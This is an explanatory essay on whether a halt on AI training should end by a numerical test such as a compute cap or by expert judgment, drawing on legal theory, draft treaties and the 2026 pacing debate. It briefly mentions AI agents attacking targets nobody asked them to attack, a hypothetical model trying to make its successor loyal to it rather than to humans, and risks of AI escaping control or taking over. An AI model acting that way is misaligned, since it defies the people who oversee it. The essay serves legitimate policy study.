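# Numerical Thresholds or Expert Judgment: How to Decide When a Halted AI Training Effort May Resume

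## What would a test for resuming AI training have to decide?

In the debate over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), a pause is a binding halt on training AI systems above some agreed limit. To train a model, developers run vast numbers of calculations over data to set its internal values. Drafters of a pause therefore commonly limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Such a limit is called a compute cap. No international pause is in force as of December 2026. Most people who propose one expect it to end, so they need a resumption test, a condition that must hold before halted training may start again.

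That condition can be a rule or a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when a law gets its content. Lawmakers fix the content of a rule before people act, while the content of a standard is decided afterward, by whoever applies it. Montana's highways have had both. In March 1996 a patrol officer ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving a new Camaro at 85 miles an hour on a dry, nearly empty rural road, under a law that told drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper" in the conditions. When Stanko's appeal reached the Montana Supreme Court, in *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the judges asked the state's attorney general what speed would have been lawful there. He could not give a number, and said it would depend even for a new car on an interstate on a clear day with light traffic. The court struck the speed provision down as too vague.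 It gave drivers no fair notice, and it listed factors such as traffic, brakes and the grade of the road without weights, which left police officers, judges and juries to decide how fast was too fast. The following year Montana adopted a rule instead, a limit of 75 miles an hour on interstates, as the Deseret News reported in *Sky no longer the limit on Montanabahn*.

In a resumption test, the rule would be a numerical threshold, under which training may resume once a system reaches a fixed value on a specified measure, such as a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method). The standard would be an expert determination, in which appointed specialists decide whether a condition stated in words holds. A hybrid test uses both. The Montana court's complaint applies fairly well to a panel told to decide whether risk is "acceptable", since its members must still weigh progress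 in one area of safety against the lack of it in another. A fixed threshold, however, can suit some cases badly, just as a 75 mph speed limit is too high on ice and needlessly low on an empty road in summer. Whether that problem justifies case-by-case judgment depends partly on what the judgment costs.

### Two ways to be wrong

Whoever applies the test can err by restarting training while the risk is still unacceptable (a false resumption) or by keeping it halted after resuming has become acceptably safe (a false hold).

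How many false holds to accept to avoid one false resumption depends on the stakes. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) regard even a 10% chance of human extinction as unacceptable. They would delay superintelligence, by which they mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, for decades if necessary. On that view a false resumption is worse than a false hold because its harm may be permanent, while a false hold only delays development. But a false hold could also cause training to restart without any test, because a government that believes the danger has passed has a reason to leave the agreement or cheat. Scher and colleagues foresee leaders weighing the risk of somebody else's covert project against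 the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence first.

The damage from a false resumption also depends on how the pause ends. *Cruxes for overhang*, an older AI Impacts analysis of caps on training compute, sets out two simple models. In one, companies jump to where they would have been without the cap. In the other, they resume at their old rate, so a two-year pause sets progress back two years. Companies would probably catch up only partway, since they learn from each larger training run and use revenue from earlier models to fund bigger ones. If there is much catching up to do, lifting the cap all at once would move developers quickly through the range of capability where safety researchers most need time. AI Impacts preferred raising the cap gradually or replacing it with safety audits of training runs. A resumption test would then have to decide how far and how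 fast training may go, as well as whether it may start.

### Why a trigger does not work in reverse

A test for resuming could reverse the condition that started the pause. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme for AI companies that comes close to this. Evaluators test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to develop biological weapons. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and all developers stop work on similar models. They investigate, put precautions in place, and resume once they reach certain safety thresholds.

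Alaga and Schuett call the danger threshold and the safety threshold two sides of the same coin, but add that it might make sense to set the safety threshold higher. To end a pause, a model would then have to pass a harder and more varied set of evaluations than the one it failed. They don't give a value for either threshold. They write that resuming would probably require a holistic evaluation of technical, social and organisational factors, and that whoever decides would probably need discretion. The decision-maker differs across the four versions of their scheme: each developer alone, the developers together, a shared auditor, or a regulator acting on an auditor's advice.

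The bar for resuming is higher because evaluators must establish that danger is acceptably low, which no single observation can do, whereas one clear sign of danger is enough to trigger a halt. When an evaluator fails to get a dangerous answer out of a model, it is hard to tell how much of that is due to the model's safety and how much to the evaluator's lack of persistence. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, gives an example. The developers of a safeguard against misuse let testers attack it for a combined 3,000 hours. Many testers got some harmful answers, but none got them on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

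Alaga and Schuett's evaluators have a trained model to examine, but under a compute cap, nobody has trained the systems whose risk is in question. Scher and colleagues would rather limit training by what the finished system can do, but they limit compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a new system's abilities before training it. The same problem applies to deciding whether to lift the limit, so evidence for resuming has to come from smaller or older models, from theory, and from the record of the safety methods and institutions that would have to contain a mistake.

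### A number on the way in, words on the way out

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would end only once there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and also "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes one of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who describes the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures and not a ban or moratorium in the usual sense. If so, the statement's effect depends on these two conditions, but it doesn't specify what share of scientists would count as broad or who would declare that consensus exists. Pollsters could measure public buy-in. In a US survey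 that Hardin reports, 64% said that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. But safety and public consent are separate questions, and a panel of AI researchers might find the risk low and still have no standing to decide whether the public accepts it.

The MIRI draft is far more exact about the halt. States would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025. Models from before the agreement could receive at most 10²³ FLOP of further training. For any run above 10²² FLOP, a developer would have to report it in advance, use only approved techniques and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Scher and colleagues call their figures best guesses, but they defend numerical limits on the grounds that operations are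 relatively easy to define and count, and that a numerical cap avoids disputes over what words mean. One precedent they cite is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

For the exit they offer no numbers. The halt is to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, and the conditions for lifting it "may include" the following:

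- a strong field of alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend) with a record, over years, of solving its problems;
- an established consensus that its methods work for superintelligence;
- strong controls on misuse and proliferation;
- a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution.

World leaders might add requirements on unemployment or the concentration of power. All of this is in the explanatory part of the paper. The draft duration article sets no end date, and it lets a state withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The amendment article requires consensus in an Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, and provides for a review conference every three years. A technical body can propose new thresholds or exempt activities that its head deems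 safe, subject to a veto by either country. The same body can stop an individual training run that shows worrying behaviour until it "deems it safe" to proceed, but the article gives no criterion for judging safety here either.

Scher and colleagues set a numerical threshold for halting training but leave the decision to resume to judgment. This is probably not just because their proposal is unfinished. A crude proxy is good enough for stopping training if it errs low, since the error only prevents some harmless training. But the same proxy can't show when to raise the limit, because a FLOP count measures the size of a run and would not change if alignment researchers solved their problem tomorrow. A fixed limit can also allow more capable models over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year.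 If that continued, a run at the limit two years from now would match a run nine times larger today, which is why they would also restrict research into better algorithms.

A test for resuming training can depend on what rivals do instead of on safety. Some writers set such conditions in the late-2026 dispute over pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without necessarily stopping it. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause by one company that ends if it does not cause others to pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would have the United States resume only if negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, and even then slowly.

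### Grading the exits

A July 2026 paper by Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, is mainly about how to exit a pause. It covers eight treaty cases. Four deal with nuclear weapons or defences against them: the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty and the 2017 treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons. The Washington Naval Treaty limited warships, and the Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of arms. The two environmental cases are the Paris Agreement on climate and the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, together with its Montreal Protocol. None of the eight specifies criteria for ending the treaty once its purpose is achieved. They mainly provide for a state that wants to leave before then. The sample is small, and some of these treaties are poor guides to a pause. Nobody expects biological weapons to become acceptable, for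 example, so the drafters of that convention had no reason to write a resumption test.

For the AI case Finke assumes a compute cap like MIRI's, with the NATO states and China as parties, which they raise in steps. A good condition for raising it should satisfy four desiderata. Accuracy means that it captures whether the risks have really fallen, even while companies work to satisfy its letter and opponents of AI work to keep the cap in place. Verifiability means that everyone can tell when the condition holds, on evidence that all parties trust. Preservation of sovereignty means that a state keeps a plausible way out if its own assessment changes. Precedent means that similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.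 The ratings for seven types of condition are qualitative:

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A record free of AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single worldwide AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
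| Withdrawal over extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Conditions specified later | N/A | High | N/A | Medium |

Only progress in preparedness, meaning safety research plus society's resilience to the effects of AI, rates high on accuracy. But Finke calls determining such progress an open problem, and nobody has yet written a test for it. A time limit is trivial to verify but takes almost no account of risk, and developers who expect no renewal could spend the term preparing to scale up. The marks for an incident-free record seem generous, since Finke concedes that good behaviour under restrictions is weak evidence about training without them, that it can be unclear which incidents to blame on AI, and that somebody who wants the cap to stay could cause incidents on purpose. Finke also rates having no condition low on precedent in the text but medium in the table.

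A council of experts could judge preparedness, but states would first have to agree on what to ask it. They might ask for the probability of human extinction over a set period, such as 25 years, with and without the agreement. Finke expects this to be difficult because a government may weigh mass unemployment against rogue AI differently from the council, or may be more or less cautious. Alternatively, states could list specific problems to be solved, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Candidates include AI with provable safety guarantees, a capable system that produces no harmful output during a fixed period of attack, and a capable model whose outputs researchers can fully explain from its internal features. States would then make much of the judgment in advance, when drafting the list. Finke doesn't recommend any particular one of these problems and considers none sufficient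 alone.

The recommendation is to postpone the choice. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would draft conditions for resuming training that cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. The parties would then need to accept these conditions. The model is the Vienna Convention, whose parties committed to research in 1985 and agreed on binding limits two years later, except that here the limits would come first and the conditions would follow. A state could withdraw over extraordinary events on four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. If the parties cannot agree on conditions after five years, they may agree to extend the agreement by two years or end it.

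MIRI's draft and Finke's recommendation differ most when governments deadlock. Under the MIRI draft, a single veto in the Executive Council keeps the cap where it is, whether or not training has become safe. Finke's terms require agreement to extend the cap, so if the parties couldn't agree, it would lapse after five years even if no one had found the risk acceptable.

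## Who wants a fixed number, and who wants a judgment?

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A day later it had more than 1,200 signatories, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Their only request was that the US government support international work on the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier".

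The statement was easy to sign because it contains no threshold, no test and no call for a pause. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who added a comment about a "deadly race" that nobody will leave unilaterally, signed the same text as Amodei, who opposes a pause. But the statement left the mechanism to be worked out later. In November, Leicht (2026) still complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means", and warned that policymakers would turn to a flawed mechanism if nobody worked out a better one first.

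By the end of that month there were two fairly definite answers. Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and proposes policy, wanted numerical limits on the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. Amodei wanted a government that could block models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities. Both answers are about slowing AI development, not restarting it after a halt. But under either one, somebody has to decide when a company may go ahead, so most of the arguments also apply to a resumption test.

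### The case for numbers

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) describes a popular scheme in which a company that wants to deploy a model must use such an argument to persuade third-party auditors that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If the auditors are unconvinced, the company halts development until it has dealt with their concerns, so in effect it may resume when they are satisfied.

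Westover's main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on "unprincipled judgements" while under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies would probably carry on as before, but with the auditors' approval. The criteria for a good safety case would also be hard to write down, so auditors could favour one company over another for reasons unrelated to safety. These are mostly fears of false resumption, but Westover also lists the risk of a false hold, in which auditors stop development for so long that an adversary builds powerful AI first.

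Better auditors would not solve every problem. Westover imagines a magic box that always correctly says whether deploying a given model would cause direct harm. Relying on the box would still leave theft unaddressed, since a spy could take a company's algorithms before the company had deployed, or even built, a dangerous model. Rivals would also find it hard to believe a company's promise to stop once the danger was near, whereas slowing down now is credible because it requires a sacrifice. Westover's stopgaps are all numerical. One would bar companies from using any model made in the last six months for AI research. Another would limit the compute they use for that research to zero, or to a tenth of what they use at the end of 2026.

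In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) develop the compute limit in more detail. Each company would log every job its chips run, sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. In their illustration, a company devotes 64% of its compute to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers. A cap on the capabilities share would shift compute towards serving customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean expect AI progress to accelerate rapidly once AI automates AI research, which they call an "intelligence explosion", and estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay this by about a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable regime in place.

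The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, argues that such limits are attractive because they are quantitative, verifiable and the same for every company. A government could not use a compute cap to punish a company it disliked. A company could still bribe officials to overlook a breach, but this would be easier to catch because the company either kept to the limit or didn't, whereas nobody can prove that an outside assessor's judgment call was biased.

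### What a compute limit misses

Advocates of numbers concede a good deal to advocates of judgment. Westover writes that ideally a competent organisation would decide, at each point in time, how much AI research to allow and of what type, but that this "isn't feasible to agree on or legislate". The best guess at an ideal regime in the August proposal is a ceiling on monthly risk, as estimated by outside assessors. So they prefer numbers partly as an interim measure. Westover wants researchers to develop a science of risk assessment while the limits hold. He also wants governments to attempt an international ban like MIRI's until there is a science of building powerful AI safely, which is again a condition stated in words rather than as a number.

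The AI Futures Project thinks judgment could do better because compute is only a proxy for risk. If a cap holds capabilities research to a constant share of compute, most of the extra time comes while AI systems are still relatively weak. Time is more useful later, when mistakes are more dangerous and the systems can do more of the safety research themselves. A cap also doesn't respond to particular evidence. If a company caught a model trying to make its successor loyal to it rather than to humans, the company ought to withdraw the model and wait for good safeguards, but a compute cap would not require this. Nor does a cap give companies any extra reason to choose a safer but less efficient design, whereas assessors could reward them for doing so.

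Applying the cap also takes judgment. Larsen and Dean count a job as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, but they admit that the category is hard to define crisply and has many edge cases. A mix of AI systems and human reviewers would classify the jobs. On the proposal's website, they warn that a company could misclassify work without explicit deception because the measure has become a target. They argue that the basic procedure is not robust enough for a real slowdown, which would create strong pressure to cheat, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

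The August proposal would avoid some of the sorting of safety research from capabilities research. Companies would have to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and publish the code and results. If a company used that compute for capabilities research, it would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might keep their best code and algorithms out of these experiments, which would make the research less useful.

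An economic model lends some support to fixing a share early. In Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a lab divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Among the constant-share rules Gan tested, committing to one before the safety technology is known has little downside, unless safety work also advances capabilities. That exception is large, because the AI Futures Project expects most research to mix the two. In the baseline, moving compute from customers to safety research, with more of it early on, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a milder starting assumption. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

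### The case for judgment

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing means companies take "adequate time" to align and safeguard their models and third-party evaluators confirm this. It does not mean halting training. He gave no figure for what is adequate. He had changed his mind about speed because AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but he argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

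His evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access, as bank supervisors sometimes do. They would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products. This addresses one worry about expert determinations, that experts see only what the company chooses to show them, but the experts would still need a way to decide how much safety is enough.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He proposes legislation to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and to limit how fast companies can use new models to build better ones, for example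 through a waiting period.

In the passages that Lifland quotes, Amodei also wants the legislation to let officials stop a company from training or deploying a model that has crossed a capability threshold "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". This power would cover internal training and use as well as commercial releases, wherever the risk to the public is unacceptable. A "well-defined administrative process" would guard against arbitrary and secretive decisions. Officials would therefore use a capability threshold to decide when to look at a model, but they would have to judge whether its safeguards were good enough for the company to proceed.

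Anthropic had already asked for something similar in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which would let government stop or discourage companies from deploying models that carry a significant risk of catastrophe, without giving it overly broad powers. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the company's confidential draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Officials would still need to judge whether a model posed such a threat.

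Lifland, who works with the AI Futures Project, replies that contested judgment calls "seem intractable to avoid" given the current science of risk assessment. He still supports the blocking power, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities in the public interest. He disagrees more sharply about time. Amodei hopes for a year or two, but Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. In August the AI Futures Project estimated that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. On Lifland's view, then, China would probably catch up during a purely domestic slowdown before anyone could make a convincing case for safety.

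Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main purposes were to secure the model's weights (the internal values that training sets) and to improve its alignment, and that Amodei said the company would wait longer if needed. The company that wants to resume is also the one that judges whether it may. Amodei calls the six weeks Anthropic gave up "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland modeled how much time the delay gave everyone else. His median estimate is that it postponed the arrival of dangerous capabilities by two or three days, because other research continued, though he suspects this is slightly too low.

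Some positions combine the two approaches. IFP, a Washington think tank, would use careful analysis to set thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research, and would have companies move resources elsewhere once they crossed one. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer compute caps to limits on which models may do AI research, but would ideally have both. They report that the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger would rather block the internal use of models, mostly as part of a risk assessment regime. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) points out that almost any of these schemes would need audited compute records, since a company could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

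### What experts thought in 2024

Two years before this dispute, researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford put many of the same questions to a wider group. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, invited 379 experts from government, business, academia and civil society, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. They rated 98 statements from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though not everyone rated all of them. These are some of the average ratings:

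| Statement | Mean |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds | 1.54 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay within a threshold | 1.44 |
| A lack of reliable ways to estimate risk makes thresholds hard to set and apply | 1.23 |
| Training compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
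| Thresholds are subject to Goodhart's law (a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure) | 1.20 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Capability thresholds should help decide whether to pause development | 0.50 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment | 0.00 |

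The respondents' views fit neither side of the 2026 dispute. They wanted tests that outsiders can verify, which favours numerical thresholds, but they were lukewarm about requiring thresholds to be numerical. Almost a third neither agreed nor disagreed that they should be, the highest neutral share for any statement. They also doubted that anyone could estimate risk reliably, which counts against leaving the decision to assessors. They disagreed most about whether to use training compute at all, and next about whether capability thresholds should decide when to pause. Respondents from the private sector tended to oppose using compute even to pick out systems for closer scrutiny, while the others tended to support it.

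Survey respondents also agreed (1.27) that a company whose model crosses a red line should pause until the model no longer exceeds it. Schuett and colleagues define a red line as a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards, so better safeguards alone could never end such a pause. The company would have to remove the capability, or someone would have to move the line. Capability thresholds, as the survey defines them, do take safeguards into account. Respondents agreed somewhat less strongly (0.83) that a company should pause when it exceeds one and cannot put adequate safeguards in place. But they also agreed (1.13) that it was unclear which safeguards would be adequate for a given level of capability.

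Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive rather than authoritative. They didn't directly ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and their questions may have implied that they are. Respondents also answered before the agent attacks and the rapid automation of AI research that prompted the 2026 proposals, so some may have changed their minds.

### Where evidence could help

Part of this dispute is about values, such as how much risk is worth taking to stay ahead of China, and evidence alone won't settle that. But both sides also rely on claims that evidence could test. Dean and Larsen's 6% is an estimate of how well an audit would work on companies that gain by misreporting, so the case for numbers depends on whether measures stay accurate when companies have that incentive. The case for judgment depends on whether experts can estimate the risk of an unprecedented event with some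 accuracy, or at least better than a crude proxy would. Westover's claim that case-by-case judgment is infeasible to agree on is a prediction about governments, which have been negotiating limits on dangerous technologies for more than a century.

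## When does it pay to write the test in advance?

A government that wants to keep hazardous chemicals out of the water supply can publish a list of banned substances, or it can ban the release of "hazardous substances" and let the courts decide case by case which substances those are. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, uses this choice to show where the costs of rules and standards fall. To write the list, officials must pay to study many substances, some of which might never be released. A standard avoids that expense at first. But every company with something to dispose of must then study its effects and guess what a court would decide, and the court must investigate if there is a dispute, whereas with a list both can just look the substance up.

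Rules therefore cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so a rule is worth writing if people will use it often enough. Many small dry cleaners dispose of much the same fluids, so it makes sense to study those fluids once and publish the answer. Studying a chemical that hardly anyone uses would probably be a waste. Kaplow credits several of these points to Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974). In the 1992 article, Kaplow also stresses that people who can find out cheaply what the law requires are more likely to do it, whereas a court's careful distinctions can guide only those who predicted them.

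Suppose a rule takes 100 (arbitrary) units of work to write and 1 unit each time someone applies it, while a standard takes 10 to write and 10 each time. After *n* uses, the rule has taken 100 + *n* units and the standard 10 + 10*n*, so the totals are equal at 10 uses. If states decide only once, by treaty, whether to lift a pause, the rule takes 101 units and the standard 20. If inspectors have to approve fifty training runs one by one, the rule takes 150 and the standard 510.

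These totals leave out mistakes. A fixed test will sometimes give a wrong answer where a specialist would have given the right one. If such mistakes add an average of 12 units per use, over and above the cost of the specialists' own mistakes, each use of the rule costs 13 units against 10 for the standard. The rule then never becomes cheaper, however often inspectors apply it:

| Number of uses | Standard | Rule | Rule with 12 units of extra error per use |
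|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 101 | 113 |
| 10 | 110 | 110 | 230 |
| 50 | 510 | 150 | 750 |

Smaller errors matter too, since with 6 units of extra error per use, the rule needs 30 uses to break even instead of 10. With 8 units it needs 90, and with 9 or more it never breaks even. If the specialists make the worse mistakes, a rule would be worth writing even for a single decision if it avoided more than 81 units of error, which is less than the cost of drafting it. When a mistake could be catastrophic, the cost of studies and hearings is tiny by comparison, so a treaty-level decision should depend much more on which form of test leads to fewer bad mistakes than on which is cheaper to run.

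### A number is not always a rule

A rule can be more detailed than a standard. Kaplow points out that a standard would let the decision-maker consider everything only if whoever applied it had almost unlimited time and money. Tax codes, for example, are far more detailed than anything a jury would come up with if asked what a taxpayer ought to pay. Kaplow therefore separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. A resumption rule could contain dozens of conditions that vary with the type of system, while a panel with two weeks to decide whether risk is acceptable might examine only three or four issues.

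Whether a test is settled in advance is also separate from whether it contains a number. If everyone knows that a court will follow a particular government study of hazardous substances, Kaplow counts the law as essentially a rule, even if its text says only "hazardous". Conversely, a treaty that allowed training to resume once the probability of catastrophe fell below 0.1% would be mostly a standard in Kaplow's terms. Nobody could apply the figure until specialists had estimated the probability, and two panels might produce very different estimates.

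Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, treats rules and standards as the ends of a spectrum. A 65 mph speed limit is still a rule if judges occasionally excuse a driver who is taking a sick friend to hospital. If they excuse drivers often and unpredictably, it becomes more like a standard. A standard can also become more like a rule. Once courts treat an earlier decision as settling that an apartment without heat is uninhabitable, part of the duty to provide a "habitable" home becomes a rule. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues could move in either direction. If its technical body often granted exemptions, the compute cap would become less of a rule. If the same body explained each decision and followed its own precedents, developers could eventually predict what it would allow.

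Kaplow is sceptical about waiting for precedents, however. Until a court settles a question, people have to do without guidance, and the court often knows little more when it decides than it did at the start. Commissioning a study straight away would usually be more efficient than waiting for a suitable case. This bears on Finke's recommendation that states halt training first and spend the next five years drafting the conditions for resuming it. The delay is worthwhile if the new organisation uses it to find out which conditions track the risk, but not if the parties are only postponing an argument about values, because they would then go five years without guidance and gain little.

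### Grounding the wrong pilots

*The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) compares three possible rules for when an airline pilot must stop flying. The first, close to the actual American rule of the time, bars pilots from flying after they turn 60. The second bars anyone who poses an "unreasonable risk of an accident". The third uses tables that combine age, experience, eyesight, blood pressure and many other measurements, and disqualifies pilots with certain combinations of values.

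Diver judges such wordings by three qualities. A *transparent* rule uses words whose meaning everyone agrees on, an *accessible* rule is easy to apply to a concrete case, and a *congruent* rule produces the results the lawmaker wanted. The age limit is transparent and accessible, but it grounds many healthy pilots (over-inclusion) and may let some dangerous younger ones fly (under-inclusion). The ban on unreasonable risk states the goal quite faithfully, but examiners will disagree about what it means. The tables might separate safe pilots from dangerous ones quite accurately, but they are hard to use.

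A test for resuming AI training could be a single score on an agreed evaluation, a finding that the risk is acceptable, or a long list of technical conditions. An over-inclusive test would keep training halted when it could safely resume (a false hold), and an under-inclusive test would let training resume when it was still unsafe (a false resumption).

Drafters can't easily solve this problem by adding exceptions either. If the law excuses pilots over 60 who are "reasonably healthy", it is vague again. An exception for those who can press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear, but strength and speed have little to do with flying. Diver adds that a list of factors helps little without stated weights, which was also the Montana court's complaint about the speed law. Scher and colleagues also list their exit conditions without weights.

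Vague wording can also cause over- and under-inclusion, because the people who apply it may misread it. A lawmaker who chooses a precise rule therefore exchanges what Diver calls "errors of misapplication" for "errors of misspecification". The 12 units of extra error in the example are the difference between the two, which somebody would have to measure. Diver describes an experiment that could help, though he considers it an expensive proxy. Researchers would ask a sample of people to apply the rule to the same hypothetical cases. Agreement among the answers would measure transparency, agreement with the lawmaker's intended answers would measure congruence, and the time people took would measure accessibility. Governments could try this with a draft resumption test by sending several panels the same invented dossiers. They would learn whether the panels agree, but they could check congruence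 only against the drafters' own opinions, since nobody yet knows the right answers.

Diver expects lawmakers to accept vague or complex rules where misclassifying a case would do great harm. He cites the US Supreme Court's objections to rigid death penalty statutes, which reflect the weight it gives to avoiding wrongful executions. This reasoning counts against relying on a single score to end a pause, but not against writing detailed conditions in advance.

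Diver also explains why officials tend to write vaguer tests for granting licences than for prohibiting conduct. The public needs to know from a prohibition what not to do. To grant a licence, officials must predict how someone will behave, often in a large and complicated matter such as a new competitor entering a market, and simple tests are bad at predicting this. The MIRI draft fits this pattern, with a numerical limit on training but conditions in words for lifting it. Diver's main exception is licensing drivers and others in great numbers, where each decision matters little and clear rules save a lot of effort. Approving AI training run by run would also involve many decisions, but a single wrong approval could matter far more.

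### How sure is sure enough?

Whichever form the test takes, it implies some view of how much risk is worth running. Let *p* be the probability that training is unsafe, *B* the benefit of resuming if it is safe, and *L* the loss from resuming if it is not. Count continuing the halt as zero. Resuming then has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*, which is positive only if

*p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*).

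If the loss would be 9 times the benefit, training should resume once *p* is below 10%. If it would be 999 times the benefit, the limit is 0.1%. To reach that limit, someone who initially thinks there is a 10% chance that training is unsafe would need evidence at least 111 times as likely if training is safe as if it is unsafe.

To write such a limit into a rule, governments would have to agree on the ratio of *L* to *B*. Suppose one government thinks a catastrophe would be 999 times as bad as the benefits of resuming are good, while another thinks it would be 99 times as bad. Their limits are 0.1% and 1%. Both could sign a treaty that required "acceptable" risk and discover their disagreement only when a panel reported a 0.5% probability of catastrophe. Diver counts reaching such agreement among the burdens of making rules, since precise lines expose conflicts of values. He predicts that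 the more lawmakers there are and the more their values differ, the more they will favour open-ended wording, especially if a smaller group will fill in the details later.

The limit also depends on what would happen during a longer halt. If another year of research would show for certain whether training was safe, and waiting would forfeit only 2% of the benefit, then resuming now would gain only that 2%. With *L* still 999 times the full benefit, the limit falls from 0.1% to about 0.002%. Governments that expect to learn a great deal soon should be much more reluctant to resume than the simple formula implies.

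But the limit rises if the halt might collapse. If keeping the halt carried a 1% chance that some country would defect and cause the same catastrophe, resuming would be the better choice at any *p* below about 1.1%, eleven times the original limit. Scher and colleagues worry about this kind of defection. Two governments could agree on the technical evidence and on how bad a catastrophe would be, and still want different limits because they disagree about how long the halt would hold.

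### One decision, many choices

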